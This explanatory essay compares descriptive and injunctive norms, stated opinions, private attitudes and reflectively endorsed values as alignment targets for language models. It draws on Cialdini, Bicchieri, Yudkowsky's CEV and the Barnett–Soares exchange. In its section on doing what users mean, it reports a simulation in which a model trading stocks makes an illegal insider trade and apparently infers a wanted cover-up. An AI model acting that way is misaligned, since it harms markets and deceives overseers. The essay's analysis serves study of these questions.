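# Surface norms, stated opinions and reflectively endorsed values as targets for language models

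## Norms, opinions and reflective values: what each means

A language model is a computer program that produces text, which developers build by training it on an enormous body of human writing. People now use these models to answer questions, write software and run errands, often with little supervision. AI alignment research tries to make such systems act in accordance with human values, but "human values" could mean several things. It could mean the rules that members of a community hold one another to, the opinions they voice, which may not match what they think in private, or the views they would hold if they knew more and had longer to consider, which might be quite different. A model could learn one of these very well and be wrong about the others.

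Someone can know what people value without being motivated by it. A swindler, for example, may understand perfectly what the victim cares about. The questions of which values a model should learn, and whether written text determines them, are about knowledge and not motivation.

### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, the model receives the beginning of a passage and predicts how it continues. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words the author wrote more probable. Over billions of passages, this favors anything that helps predict human writing, including a grasp of what people praise, condemn and take for granted. Predictions are judged only against what somebody wrote, so a sincere tribute to a boss and an insincere one count equally.

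Post-training then changes which continuations the model tends to give. In a common version, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater or another model picks the better one. Developers use many of these picks to fit a reward function, a formula that scores answers, and then train the model toward answers that score well. Some developers have the judging model apply a list of written principles, and some methods train on the picks directly, without a separate reward function.

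Researchers can do all of this without defining "values", and most have not. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and closely read the 94 they judged to be centrally about value alignment. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the model should follow.

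The 79% is less reliable than it looks. The annotators agreed about three times in four on whether a paper defined value, and their agreement beyond chance was low (a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The 82% partly reflects the sampling, since papers that cite four works on human feedback will naturally lean toward preferences. Still, the practice that Smart and colleagues describe matters for the choice of target, because a rater's pick between two answers is an opinion the rater states to an employer at work. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote one of the four starting papers in 2022, acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values more broadly.

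### What people do and what they approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a situation, or what others believe they do. An injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of, backed by praise or sanction. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what their neighbors approve of.

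In a hospital parking garage without trash cans, experimenters left a handbill under the windshield wiper of every car and watched what returning visitors did with it. They littered the floor with wrappers and cigarette butts for some visitors and swept it clean for others. In the littered garage, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice first walked past and dropped a handbill, drawing the visitor's attention to the floor, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Disapproval of littering was widespread and did not depend on the state of the floor. The evidence of how other people behaved did change, and visitors acted on it.

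FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms* describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues that again found the main result, that the state of the surroundings influences littering. Cialdini and colleagues had also expected a single piece of litter in a clean place to make people more careful, but the replication found that even one piece could lead people to litter more.

The descriptive and injunctive norms of a group together make up its surface norms. The word "surface" is apt because both can persist without private agreement, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most exact account of how. According to Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet these conditions:

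- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of a certain type.
- They prefer to follow it in those situations, provided that they expect enough other people to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, perhaps with sanctions for those who do not (a normative expectation).

A rule can meet this definition even if no one likes it. Bicchieri's example is a community in which many women dislike wearing the veil. Each sees the others wearing it, assumes they do so out of religious conviction, and wears it too, so the rule goes unchallenged even though few sincerely support it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most others privately think. People can also underestimate how widely a practice is accepted. When researchers in Oregon in the early 1970s asked landlords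 whether they would rent to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes but guessed that only half of the others would.

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) distinguishes empirical expectations, which are first-order beliefs about what others will do, from normative expectations, which are second-order beliefs about what others believe one should do. Both differ from personal normative beliefs, which are a person's own views of what people ought to do. Where personal belief and normative expectation conflict, Bicchieri predicts that people will follow the expectation. For example, bribery may be widespread in a country where the law forbids it and many citizens sincerely condemn it. Knowing only that a particular citizen condemns corruption is therefore not enough to safely predict what that citizen will do at the permit office.

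Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" only for patterns that people keep up because others do, such as a fashion. Residents of Pittsburgh wear coats in winter because it is cold, so Bicchieri counts that as a shared habit. Cialdini and colleagues use the term more loosely, and their sense includes coat-wearing. The looser sense suits language models better, since any regularity in what people do helps a model predict text, whatever sustains it.

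### What people say, think, and would think

A stated opinion is the view a person voices in writing, in speech or to a pollster, while a private attitude is the view the person holds, whether or not they voice it. The two can differ because of politeness, caution or ambition. Economists use the term preference falsification when people voice a view other than their own because of social pressure. Bicchieri's personal normative beliefs are private attitudes about what people ought to do.

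Reflectively endorsed values are those a person or group would stand by after learning more, reasoning carefully and hearing the best objections, so they may not be held by anyone yet. Defining them requires a procedure, known as an idealization, for getting from present attitudes to considered ones. It specifies how much information and time people would have and which objections they would hear. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested in 2004 that a machine should aim at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. Unlike a private attitude, which someone holds today, a reflectively endorsed value is a forecast of where a procedure would lead, and two sensible procedures might lead to different values.

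### One question with five answers

Suppose a company has 100 employees, and over a few years each of them notices a colleague padding an expense claim. Should an employee who notices the padding report it? The figures that follow are invented.

| What a model could learn | How one might measure it | Employees out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive norm | Count those who report the colleague | 15 |
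| Injunctive norm | Count those who stand by someone who has reported, instead of shunning that person | 35 |
| Stated opinion | Ask in a signed staff survey whether reporting is right | 85 |
| Private attitude | Ask the same thing under a secrecy that employees trust | 55 |
| Reflectively endorsed values | Ask again after everyone has learned the facts and heard the best case on each side | 70 |

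A single ordinary workforce can produce all five numbers. Of 100 employees, 55 privately think that a witness should report. All 55 say so in the signed survey, and so do 30 of the other 45 because the personnel department will read the answers, for a total of 85. When somebody reports a colleague, 20 of the 55 supporters join in shunning the person who reported, since they assume that the rest of the office is hostile. The other 35 offer support. Only 15 employees are willing to report a colleague and be shunned for it.

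Then the company lays out the facts and lets both sides argue. Ten of the 55 supporters change their minds when they learn that the firm dismisses people for a first offense of any size. Twenty-five of the 45 opponents change theirs when they learn that padded claims come out of everyone's bonus. That leaves 55 − 10 + 25 = 70 supporters.

A model would advise a witness to keep quiet if it followed the majority on the descriptive or injunctive norm, and to report if it followed the majority on stated opinion, private attitude or reflective values. Support for reporting would range from a bare majority to near consensus across the last three.

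Nor does knowing one figure settle the next. Write *p* for the number who privately favor reporting, *a* for the supporters who change their minds on reflection and *b* for the opponents who do. The reflective figure is

*r* = *p* − *a* + *b*,

where *a* can be anything from 0 to *p*, and *b* anything from 0 to 100 − *p*. With *p* at 55, *r* could therefore be any number from 0 to 100. Perfect knowledge of private attitudes puts no limit on it; only evidence about how people change their minds does. The same reasoning applies to the step from stated opinion to private attitude, with people who feign approval and people who conceal it in place of those who change their minds. This is a point about what is possible, of course. On many questions the figures will sit close together. Almost everyone refrains from murder, condemns it, says so, means it, and would go on meaning it after any amount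 of argument, and there the choice of target hardly matters.

Language models already answer differently when the wording of such a question changes. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports a test of six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses a fraud, a burglary or an assault by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models nearly always answered yes when asked whether reporting is right, with a median above 90% for every model. They answered yes far less often when asked whether people do report, especially when the offender was close to the witness. In one case, o3-mini answered that reporting a best friend for burglary was right but predicted that people would not do it. When asked whether they themselves report, the models gave answers closer to their answers about what is right than to their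 predictions about people.

So these models do distinguish the descriptive norm from some kind of "ought", but it is less clear which kind. The experimenters treat "Is it right to report?" as a question about the injunctive norm, but a yes could equally reflect the opinion people usually state or the one they would reach on reflection. In the invented company, an employee's answer to the same question might correspond to the 85, the 55 or the 70.

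### The complexity-of-value argument

How much the choice of target matters depends partly on an argument about wishes. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. This person owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes whatever outcome its user specifies more probable. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and sets the device to favor futures in which her body is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, quickly moving it away from the center.

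A rule against explosions does not help, because the mother instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and its settings make it very unlikely that anyone will press it. A burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button, which satisfies the settings but does not reduce the user's regret.

The argument that the story illustrates runs as follows.

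1. People judge an outcome by many things at once. The user wants the mother alive, and also unburned, free of trauma and in touch with her family, and would prefer that the family dog survived too.
2. No single measure, such as happiness or reproductive fitness, stands in for all of these. A full description of the judgments a person would make has a finite length, but a long one.
3. Any goal much shorter than that description leaves out something people care about.
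4. A powerful optimizer, meaning a system that searches a vast range of possibilities for the outcome that scores highest on its goal, will find routes to the goal that its user never considered.
5. Whatever the goal omits has no weight in the score, so the optimizer will sacrifice it for even a slight gain.
6. The user cannot repair the goal by adding exceptions one at a time, because nobody can foresee all the routes.
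7. A powerful optimizer with a simplified version of human values will therefore tend to produce outcomes that people reject.

Yudkowsky puts the conclusion more bluntly: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Yudkowsky frames this step in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given thing. That length has an exact definition, but no general method can compute it, and the essay gives no estimate for human values. Yudkowsky supports the step with examples, asking whether it would be worth losing every copy of a Bach fugue to save the mother, and what if she had eighteen months to live. Each question raises a consideration that the previous answers did not cover, so a short summary of human values looks unlikely but remains possible. Steps 4 and 5 concern systems that search very widely,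 and they apply less strongly to a system with one bounded job.

Step 6 bears on learning from text. *Value is complex and fragile*, a short retelling of the argument, gives the example of baking a cake. A baker from outside our evolutionary history would need to be told not to add squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. Cookbooks don't mention this because their readers would never think of it. People may likewise never write down some of what they care about most firmly. But a system that has seen thousands of recipes could infer the rule from what they all contain.

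That possibility of inference changes what the argument rules out, because a short pointer can pick out a long description. Barnett (2023) made this kind of point after the release of GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he holds that the complexity of value is a reason for engineers to have a machine learn human values instead of writing them out by hand, and that it implies little else about how hard alignment is. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his own essay saying that it concerns how much has to go into a machine's goals, and that he never meant it as a claim about what a machine could predict or understand.

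The seven steps describe how people "judge" outcomes but do not specify which judgments the pointer refers to. The "would" in the essay's phrase "all the judgments you would make" can be read in two ways. It may mean the verdicts an ordinary person would give today on seeing each outcome, which are private attitudes, or the verdicts the same person would give after learning more and thinking harder. In the invented company, the counts under these two readings differ by 15 employees.

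## The case that ordinary human judgment is the right target

If "all the judgments you would make" means the judgments an ordinary person would make today, language models may already supply most of them. Matthew Barnett argues along these lines in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which he addressed to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In Barnett's view, they used to describe specifying human values as a hard problem in its own right, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was evidence that they had overestimated its difficulty.

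### A function that people can query

MIRI called the problem value identification, or "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". By Barnett's definition, solving it means having a function that rates how good an outcome is. The ratings must match those of ordinary people fairly accurately, and engineers must be able to read and use them.

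That last condition separates value identification from understanding. An AI might understand human values perfectly and still not help us tell good outcomes from bad, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett found that it generally gave reasonable replies to ethical questions and did what he intended rather than what he literally asked. He concluded that it could point out good and bad outcomes about as well as an average person, at least in text. An engineer could then describe an outcome to a successor of GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and use the reply to score another system during training.

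Earlier writers expected this part to be difficult, mainly because human values are complex. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". GPT-4 acquired its ability from general training on text and human feedback, without anyone writing out a theory of value for it. If the ability is real, the task was easier than Soares suggested.

It also matters when machines learn what people want. Both sides assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would work this out, but by then it might be too powerful for its makers to correct. People can build with a function that they can query earlier, while the systems are still fairly weak. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected computers to master language only shortly before they became dangerous, and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect the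 language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

Barnett's claim that GPT-4 does "about as well as an average person" is based on everyday use of the model, not on a comparison with a panel of people, though researchers have measured how well models predict everyday norms. An engineer who builds a scoring function out of a language model also has to choose what to ask it. The right wording isn't obvious, and the choice partly determines which target the function represents. In the 2026 test of six models on witnessed crimes, the models' answers changed considerably when the question changed from whether reporting the crimes is right to whether people report them.

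### What Barnett does not claim

Barnett claims only that people now have something close to an adequate function. This leaves open how to make a powerful system care about what the function measures, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Many readers took him to be saying that MIRI had expected AI to be incapable of understanding human values, but he says several times that he is not, and he calls that account of MIRI's views a strawman.

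In the discussion that followed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett also named problems the function would leave unsolved. A human-level specification might produce strange errors if a system optimized it to the extreme, and human values might drift as culture changes. An AI that shared every human value except the rule against murder could still cause a catastrophe. He proposed training AI of roughly human ability with a model like GPT-4 as the judge. He thought this general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, assuming someone also solves the problem of motivation. Millions of such systems could then help with the harder problem of superintelligence.

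This makes ordinary judgment easier to defend as a target, because that judgment only has to be good enough to train systems of about human ability, whose actions people can still follow. A bounded task might require even less.

### Which judgments the earlier writers meant

A critic could reply that MIRI always wanted something better than ordinary judgment. Barnett considers that standard unreasonable and argues that it does not fit what MIRI's members wrote.

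Barnett's main evidence is the passage in which Yudkowsky says that a finite message could describe all the judgments "you would make". Yudkowsky starts from the claim that "your brain is not infinitely complicated", which Barnett takes to imply that the judgments are essentially already in the brain. This is a natural reading, because the judgments of an idealized self would depend on facts and arguments that the person has not yet met, as well as on the person's current brain.

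Barnett's second piece of evidence is Soares's 2017 talk about a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps pouring until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and explained that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Mickey can see that a flood is bad without a period of reflection. Likewise, the child whose mother is in the burning building would reject the explosion at once.

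Yudkowsky has also written that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he means getting an AI that does not kill everybody, not matching exact human values or settling dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Barnett therefore reads coherent extrapolated volition as the best result to hope for if every other part of alignment were solved, not as the minimum needed for survival.

One article Barnett cites is harder to fit to his reading. Published on Arbital, an online reference site where MIRI explained its ideas, it describes the desired function as one that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". That sounds like more than an average person's opinion, and Barnett notes that the article's next paragraph mentions coherent extrapolated volition. He acknowledges that his own definition requires V only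 at the level at which an ordinary human can reveal it.

The earlier writers seem to have had both targets in mind, since their stories are about failures that anyone would recognize, but the target in their more formal description is closer to an ideal. The 2007 essay and the 2017 talk do support Barnett, and they matter for more than the history of the debate. If the feared disasters were ones an ordinary person would condemn on sight, a function with ordinary judgment would give them a low score.

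Barnett also makes an argument that does not depend on old texts. He asks whether a very moral and intelligent human would destroy the world after becoming godlike with their moral faculties intact. If not, human-level moral judgment seems sufficient. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because such a person would keep learning and thinking after gaining the power, and a good result might come more from that reflection than from their original opinions. In a related reply, Soares argued that answering dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough to find goals worth optimizing without limit.

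### Is a large network a short specification?

A commenter, Linch, restated the argument in terms of program length, and Barnett largely agreed with the summary. If someone had told you in 2000 that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly, without relying on complicated software elsewhere, you should have concluded that human values are not very complex. You could also have trained an AI to optimize the program's output, if you knew how to give an AI a goal at all.

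Linch then says that by 2023 people had such a program, if some requirements are relaxed. It was part of GPT-4's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of 100 lines. It was imperfect, about as good as what a person at the 85th percentile could produce. It also worked for almost all the variations in wording that come up in practice, unless someone was trying to trick it. Since GPT-4's weights encode a great deal besides human values, the part that represents those values must be simpler than the whole. Linch infers that human values are probably not much more complex than GPT-4, and possibly much simpler.

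How much this shows depends on what counts as part of the program. Write *K*(*V*) for the Kolmogorov complexity of human verdicts *V*, and *K*(*V* | *M*) for the length of the shortest program that computes them when it can call on a trained model *M*. If the model's verdicts are accurate, then

*K*(*V*) ≤ *K*(*M*) + *K*(*V* | *M*) + *c*,

where *c* is a small overhead for joining the two parts. The last part of the program can be very short, since it only has to send the model a question and read the reply. But anyone who starts without the model has to count the model's length as well.

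OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but another commenter put it at about 1,000 times that of the human genome. The genome has roughly 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, so GPT-4 would take up about 750 gigabytes. A hundred lines of code might take up 4 kilobytes, so by this rough estimate the network is nearly 200 million times longer than the program in Linch's thought experiment. The code that trains a network is much shorter than the network itself, but it also needs the training text, which is enormous.

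GPT-4 is therefore not a short specification in the sense the thought experiment needs. It puts an upper limit on the complexity of the judgments it reproduces, but that limit is very high. The commenter who made the comparison with the genome pointed out that Yudkowsky had traced human values to the genome. That would make them far simpler than GPT-4, so it would not be surprising that GPT-4 can encode them.

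The ceiling also applies only to what the model gets right. Linch assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a perfect description would not be much longer than a good one. One rule produces most English plurals, for example, but "children", "mice" and "oxen" have to be listed separately. A ceiling on today's judgments is also little evidence about the judgments people would reach after long deliberation, because a program for those would also have to capture how people change their minds.

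This objection does not defeat Barnett's argument, because he later explained that his main point was that people now have an explicit representation of values that is easy to compute, rather than that values are simple. In the notation above, *K*(*V* | *M*) is small and *M* already exists. He accepted another commenter's version, in which a short piece of code asks GPT what is good.

One participant objected that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good. Its instructions would be equally short, and nobody thinks phoning strangers solves part of the alignment problem, so a short pointer is not much of an achievement by itself. Defenders of Barnett replied that a person on the phone would lack context and be too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a language model can be built into the system that needs the advice. That is a real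 advantage, since training may require a vast number of verdicts. But easier access doesn't improve ordinary judgment, so it helps only if that judgment is already good enough.

### A task that models will not do by 2028

In his exchange with Soares after *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett asked his opponents to name a kind of moral reflection or value specification that humans can do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. He admitted that such a prediction would probably be hard to make precise. He also offered to consider a bet against anyone who doubted that AI would soon tell valuable outcomes from worthless ones about as reliably as people do.

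This challenge is fair for ordinary judgment, since experimenters can put the same cases to models and to a panel of people and compare the answers. It is less fair to someone who thinks the right target is what people would endorse on reflection, because humans cannot yet reliably produce that answer either. In the invented company, a model could learn that 55 employees privately favor reporting, and so pass a test of private attitudes, without learning that 70 would favor it after hearing the facts and arguments.

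Barnett answered that if ordinary humans cannot identify what is worth optimizing for, then either no humans can or only extraordinary ones can. He let humans use indirect methods and deliberate in groups, and he allowed models the same help. This is a good argument against setting a target that nobody could reach. However, a group that deliberates may finish with opinions that few of its members held at the start, so by letting deliberation count, Barnett moves from ordinary judgment toward reflectively endorsed values. Soares suggested one task, inventing something like coherent extrapolated volition without having read about it, but he thought it only tangentially tested the ability in dispute.

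### Doing what users mean

Barnett has since put more weight on a simpler observation. In a 2024 reply to the note that Yudkowsky had added to the 2007 essay, he wrote that a general case for optimism would have rested on the fact that GPT-4 seems to try to do what users want when they give it instructions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) extend this to later models in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that language models became dramatically more controllable and compliant with user instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them in later versions. They also continue the demand for predictions, objecting that a theory about future superintelligence cannot be refuted if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and so have a commercial stake in the question.

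This newer evidence is broad, but following a user's intention is different from judging outcomes as an ordinary person would. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next*, a post from November 2025, discusses a simulation in which a model works as a stock trader. A human trader warns of a possible downturn and says that everyone is counting on the model. The model weighs the risk of insider trading against the risk of doing nothing and buys 2,000 shares. According to the post, the model inferred that its user wanted the illegal trade and a cover-up. If so, it did what the user meant, but also something that most people would call wrong. If that explanation is mistaken, the episode counts against the claim that models do what users mean.

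Barnett and colleagues argue that training predicts what a person will care about, and it probably does. In their example, a person raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. But that person absorbs the culture's prevailing judgment, which its members might give up after learning more about credit.

Some people who think alignment is hard accept part of this case. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* grants that overseeing systems less intelligent than humans "should not be that hard", and says the difficulty lies in overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. An ordinary person can see at once that a flooded room is a bad outcome, but may be unable to judge a plan whose consequences nobody has explained.

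## The case that values on reflection are the right target

The argument for reflectively endorsed values starts from the observation that people often change their minds about a plan once someone explains its consequences, and usually trust their later judgment more. An AI that acted only on people's current views would also act on their mistakes, including ones they would be glad to have corrected.

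Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, adds that whole societies make such errors. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to many people, and he expects that some current practice will one day look as bad. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. A powerful machine built in the American South in 1800 to follow voters' ordinary judgment would have protected slavery. Barnett's function would likewise carry the moral blind spots of its period.

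### What CEV extrapolates

Yudkowsky introduces his proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and says that Fred's volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper works this out by considering what Fred would want if one of his beliefs were different.

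Most questions require larger changes. CEV stands for what humanity would want under four conditions:

- **If we knew more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **If we thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky includes thinking better under this heading.
- **If we were more the people we wished we were.** Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.
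- **If we had grown up farther together.** People's views develop through living and arguing with others, so the procedure has to model their interactions and not just each person alone.

People's own wishes also determine which of their desires the procedure should count. The AI approximates the opinions a person would hold after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and growing up for fifty years. The paper describes this aim but not how to engineer it.

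Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument, and at a long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

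He does not want people to treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting each other and too eager to interfere for someone's own good.

### Whose wishes count, and what happens when they conflict

CEV extrapolates the volition of everyone now alive. Yudkowsky defends this by asking what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building their own AI who sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He could not persuade them to adopt his values, but he might persuade them to distrust their present selves and to include all of humanity in case their own errors were too deep to correct. They would want him to do the same, so he follows the advice himself.

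Extrapolated wishes may still conflict, so the AI is supposed to act only where they cohere, meaning that many people's wishes agree strongly, are clear and predictable, and meet no strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote, since a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The AI would also need much broader agreement to steer humanity toward one specific future than to rule one out. Yudkowsky thinks that if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, the AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in encouraging them to fill their lives with them.

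Later in the same paper he partly withdrew these rules, because they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt. He came to see CEV as a starting procedure, meant mainly for finding out what humanity would want in its place.

Yudkowsky expects some agreement because many disputes depend on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would disown. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. But he does not want the AI to manufacture agreement. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. If no coherent answer emerges, the designers may vary how far the procedure extrapolates and try one alternative order for its steps. If that doesn't work either, they should accept that humanity does not want anything in this sense, and the project should fail safely.

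Coherence does not guarantee a good result either. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80% of people would grow into selfish adults and vote to exclude the other 20%. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because that would impose the programmers' own values and he expects he would get at least three rights out of ten wrong. His safeguard is a person called the Last Judge, who might inspect the predicted outcome and could only approve it or shut the project down.

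### Earlier accounts in philosophy

Philosophers had already described ways of getting from present attitudes to better ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the goal of one such method reflective equilibrium. A person starts with considered judgments, the ones they make calmly and confidently, and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit. In the wide version of the method, they also weigh rival principles and the arguments for them.

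Full-information theories concern what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, on these theories, a person's good depends on what they would want if they were well informed about their options, not on what they want now. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but still benefit from eating it.

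These theories differ over what the informed person does. Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton treats the informed self as an adviser, so that a person's good is what that self would want the actual person to want. This explains why a map is good for a lost person even though the informed self, who already knows the way, has no use for one. Michael Smith applies a similar idea to reasons for action and argues that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances.

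CEV resembles full-information theories in its first condition and reflective equilibrium in its demand that the result survive scrutiny. Unlike both, it combines the wishes of billions of people into one answer. Railton and Smith offer accounts of what is good or what people have reason to do. Yudkowsky claims less for CEV, saying that a CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would not feel obliged to change his opinions to match it.

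### Soares's reply to Barnett

Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 answers ethical questions about as well as an average person. Nate Soares replied that he did not dispute this but did not see why it mattered much. A model may know that you should call an ambulance when someone is in labor and your car has a flat tire, but Soares thinks the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimizes for them. He does not think a person's answers to dilemmas contain this information, however good the answers are.

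Soares imagines copying a person's mind into a computer many times, so that the copies form a civilization. That civilization might eventually produce a wonderful future by inventing concepts, arguing and correcting itself, but very little of this process shows up when the original person answers a questionnaire. Soares therefore denies that ordinary people can directly name what is worth optimizing for. He says sufficiently careful people could specify it indirectly, by pointing a machine at a process of human reflection instead of a list of answers.

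The pointer must also pick out the right process of reflection. A superintelligence could aim at what careful humans would conclude, or at what a language model's picture of a human would conclude. Soares expects the second aim to turn out significantly worse, because subtle flaws in the model's picture of how people reflect would compound into large differences in the final goals.

Whether flaws compound depends on the process. Suppose, as a simplification, that one could measure the gap between the values a real person reaches and the values a model predicts. Each step of reflection adds a new error of at most *ε* and multiplies the existing gap by *L*. After *n* steps the gap is at most

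*ε*(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ⁿ⁻¹).

With *ε* = 0.01 and *L* = 0.9, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.1, however long the reflection lasts. With *L* = 1.1, it can reach about 11.6 after 50 steps, more than 1,000 times the error of a single step. Soares's warning holds if reflection magnifies small differences. If reflection tends to shrink them, a slightly wrong model might still end up close to the right values. Nobody has measured anything like *L* for human moral thought.

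Another commenter thought that the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value and what they would do. GPT-4 can supply those answers, and so can a random passer-by. The writers at MIRI meant the output of CEV. Finding it would require new moral ideas and arguments, which this commenter thought was about as hard as making scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also doubted that this second sense defines anything coherent.

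The diagnosis explains much of the frustration in the exchange, because Barnett could point to a real achievement and Soares could agree with him about the facts without changing his mind. But it groups stated opinions and private attitudes together as "what you get by asking", even though the two differed widely in the invented company. The verdict on GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about later models, but the difference in meaning does not depend on how capable a model is.

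### Two orders of reflection, two stable views

If reflection can end in different places, "what people would endorse on reflection" may not name a single target. An invented example shows how this can happen to one person who reasons carefully. Ruth has opinions about six things that someone might say, and wants a principle that fits them. She considers two:

- **Honesty:** never tell a lie.
- **Kindness:** say whatever leads to the least suffering.

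Assume that each lie in the last four cases would spare more suffering than it causes.

| Is it acceptable to tell … | At the start | Honesty first | Kindness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a buyer that a car with failing brakes is safe? | No | No | No |
| a child, truthfully, that an injection will be over in a second? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a woman in her last hour that her son is safe, when he died that morning? | Yes | No | Yes |
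| a bride at the altar that her dress is lovely, when it isn't? | Yes | No | Yes |
| a man with a year to live that he is healthy? | No | No | Yes |
| a friend about to marry that her fiancé has been faithful, when he hasn't? | No | No | Yes |

Ruth adopts a principle if it fits more than half of her six judgments, and then changes the judgments that don't fit. After that, she switches only if another principle fits her current judgments better. At the start, honesty and kindness each fit four of the six.

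If Ruth reads the case for honesty first, she adopts it and changes her mind about the dying woman and the bride. Kindness now fits only two of her judgments, so she rejects it. If she reads the case for kindness first, she adopts that instead, changes her mind about the dying man and the friend, and rejects honesty because it fits only two. She has the same information and follows the same rule either way. Both views are stable, since going over the arguments again would change neither.

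A defender of idealization could reply that Ruth revised her judgments too soon. A third principle would permit a lie only when it spares suffering and the truth could not help the person decide anything. This principle fits all six of her original judgments, and she would have chosen it if she had compared all three principles before revising any judgment. Once she has adopted honesty or kindness, it fits only four of her revised judgments, so she would no longer choose it. A better procedure can therefore remove some of the dependence on order. But it needs every good principle to be available at the start, and people usually think of new principles only after using old ones for a while.

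The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem on a larger scale in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), where he observes that people form many of their values by accident. In his example, you meet a woman who admires the Stoics, follow her to another state when she moves there for medical training, and end up reading Seneca and spending your time with libertarians. A more ideal process of forming values might contain accidents too, and learning every fact would not necessarily undo their effects. Two versions of you might read the same books in different orders and come to care about different things.

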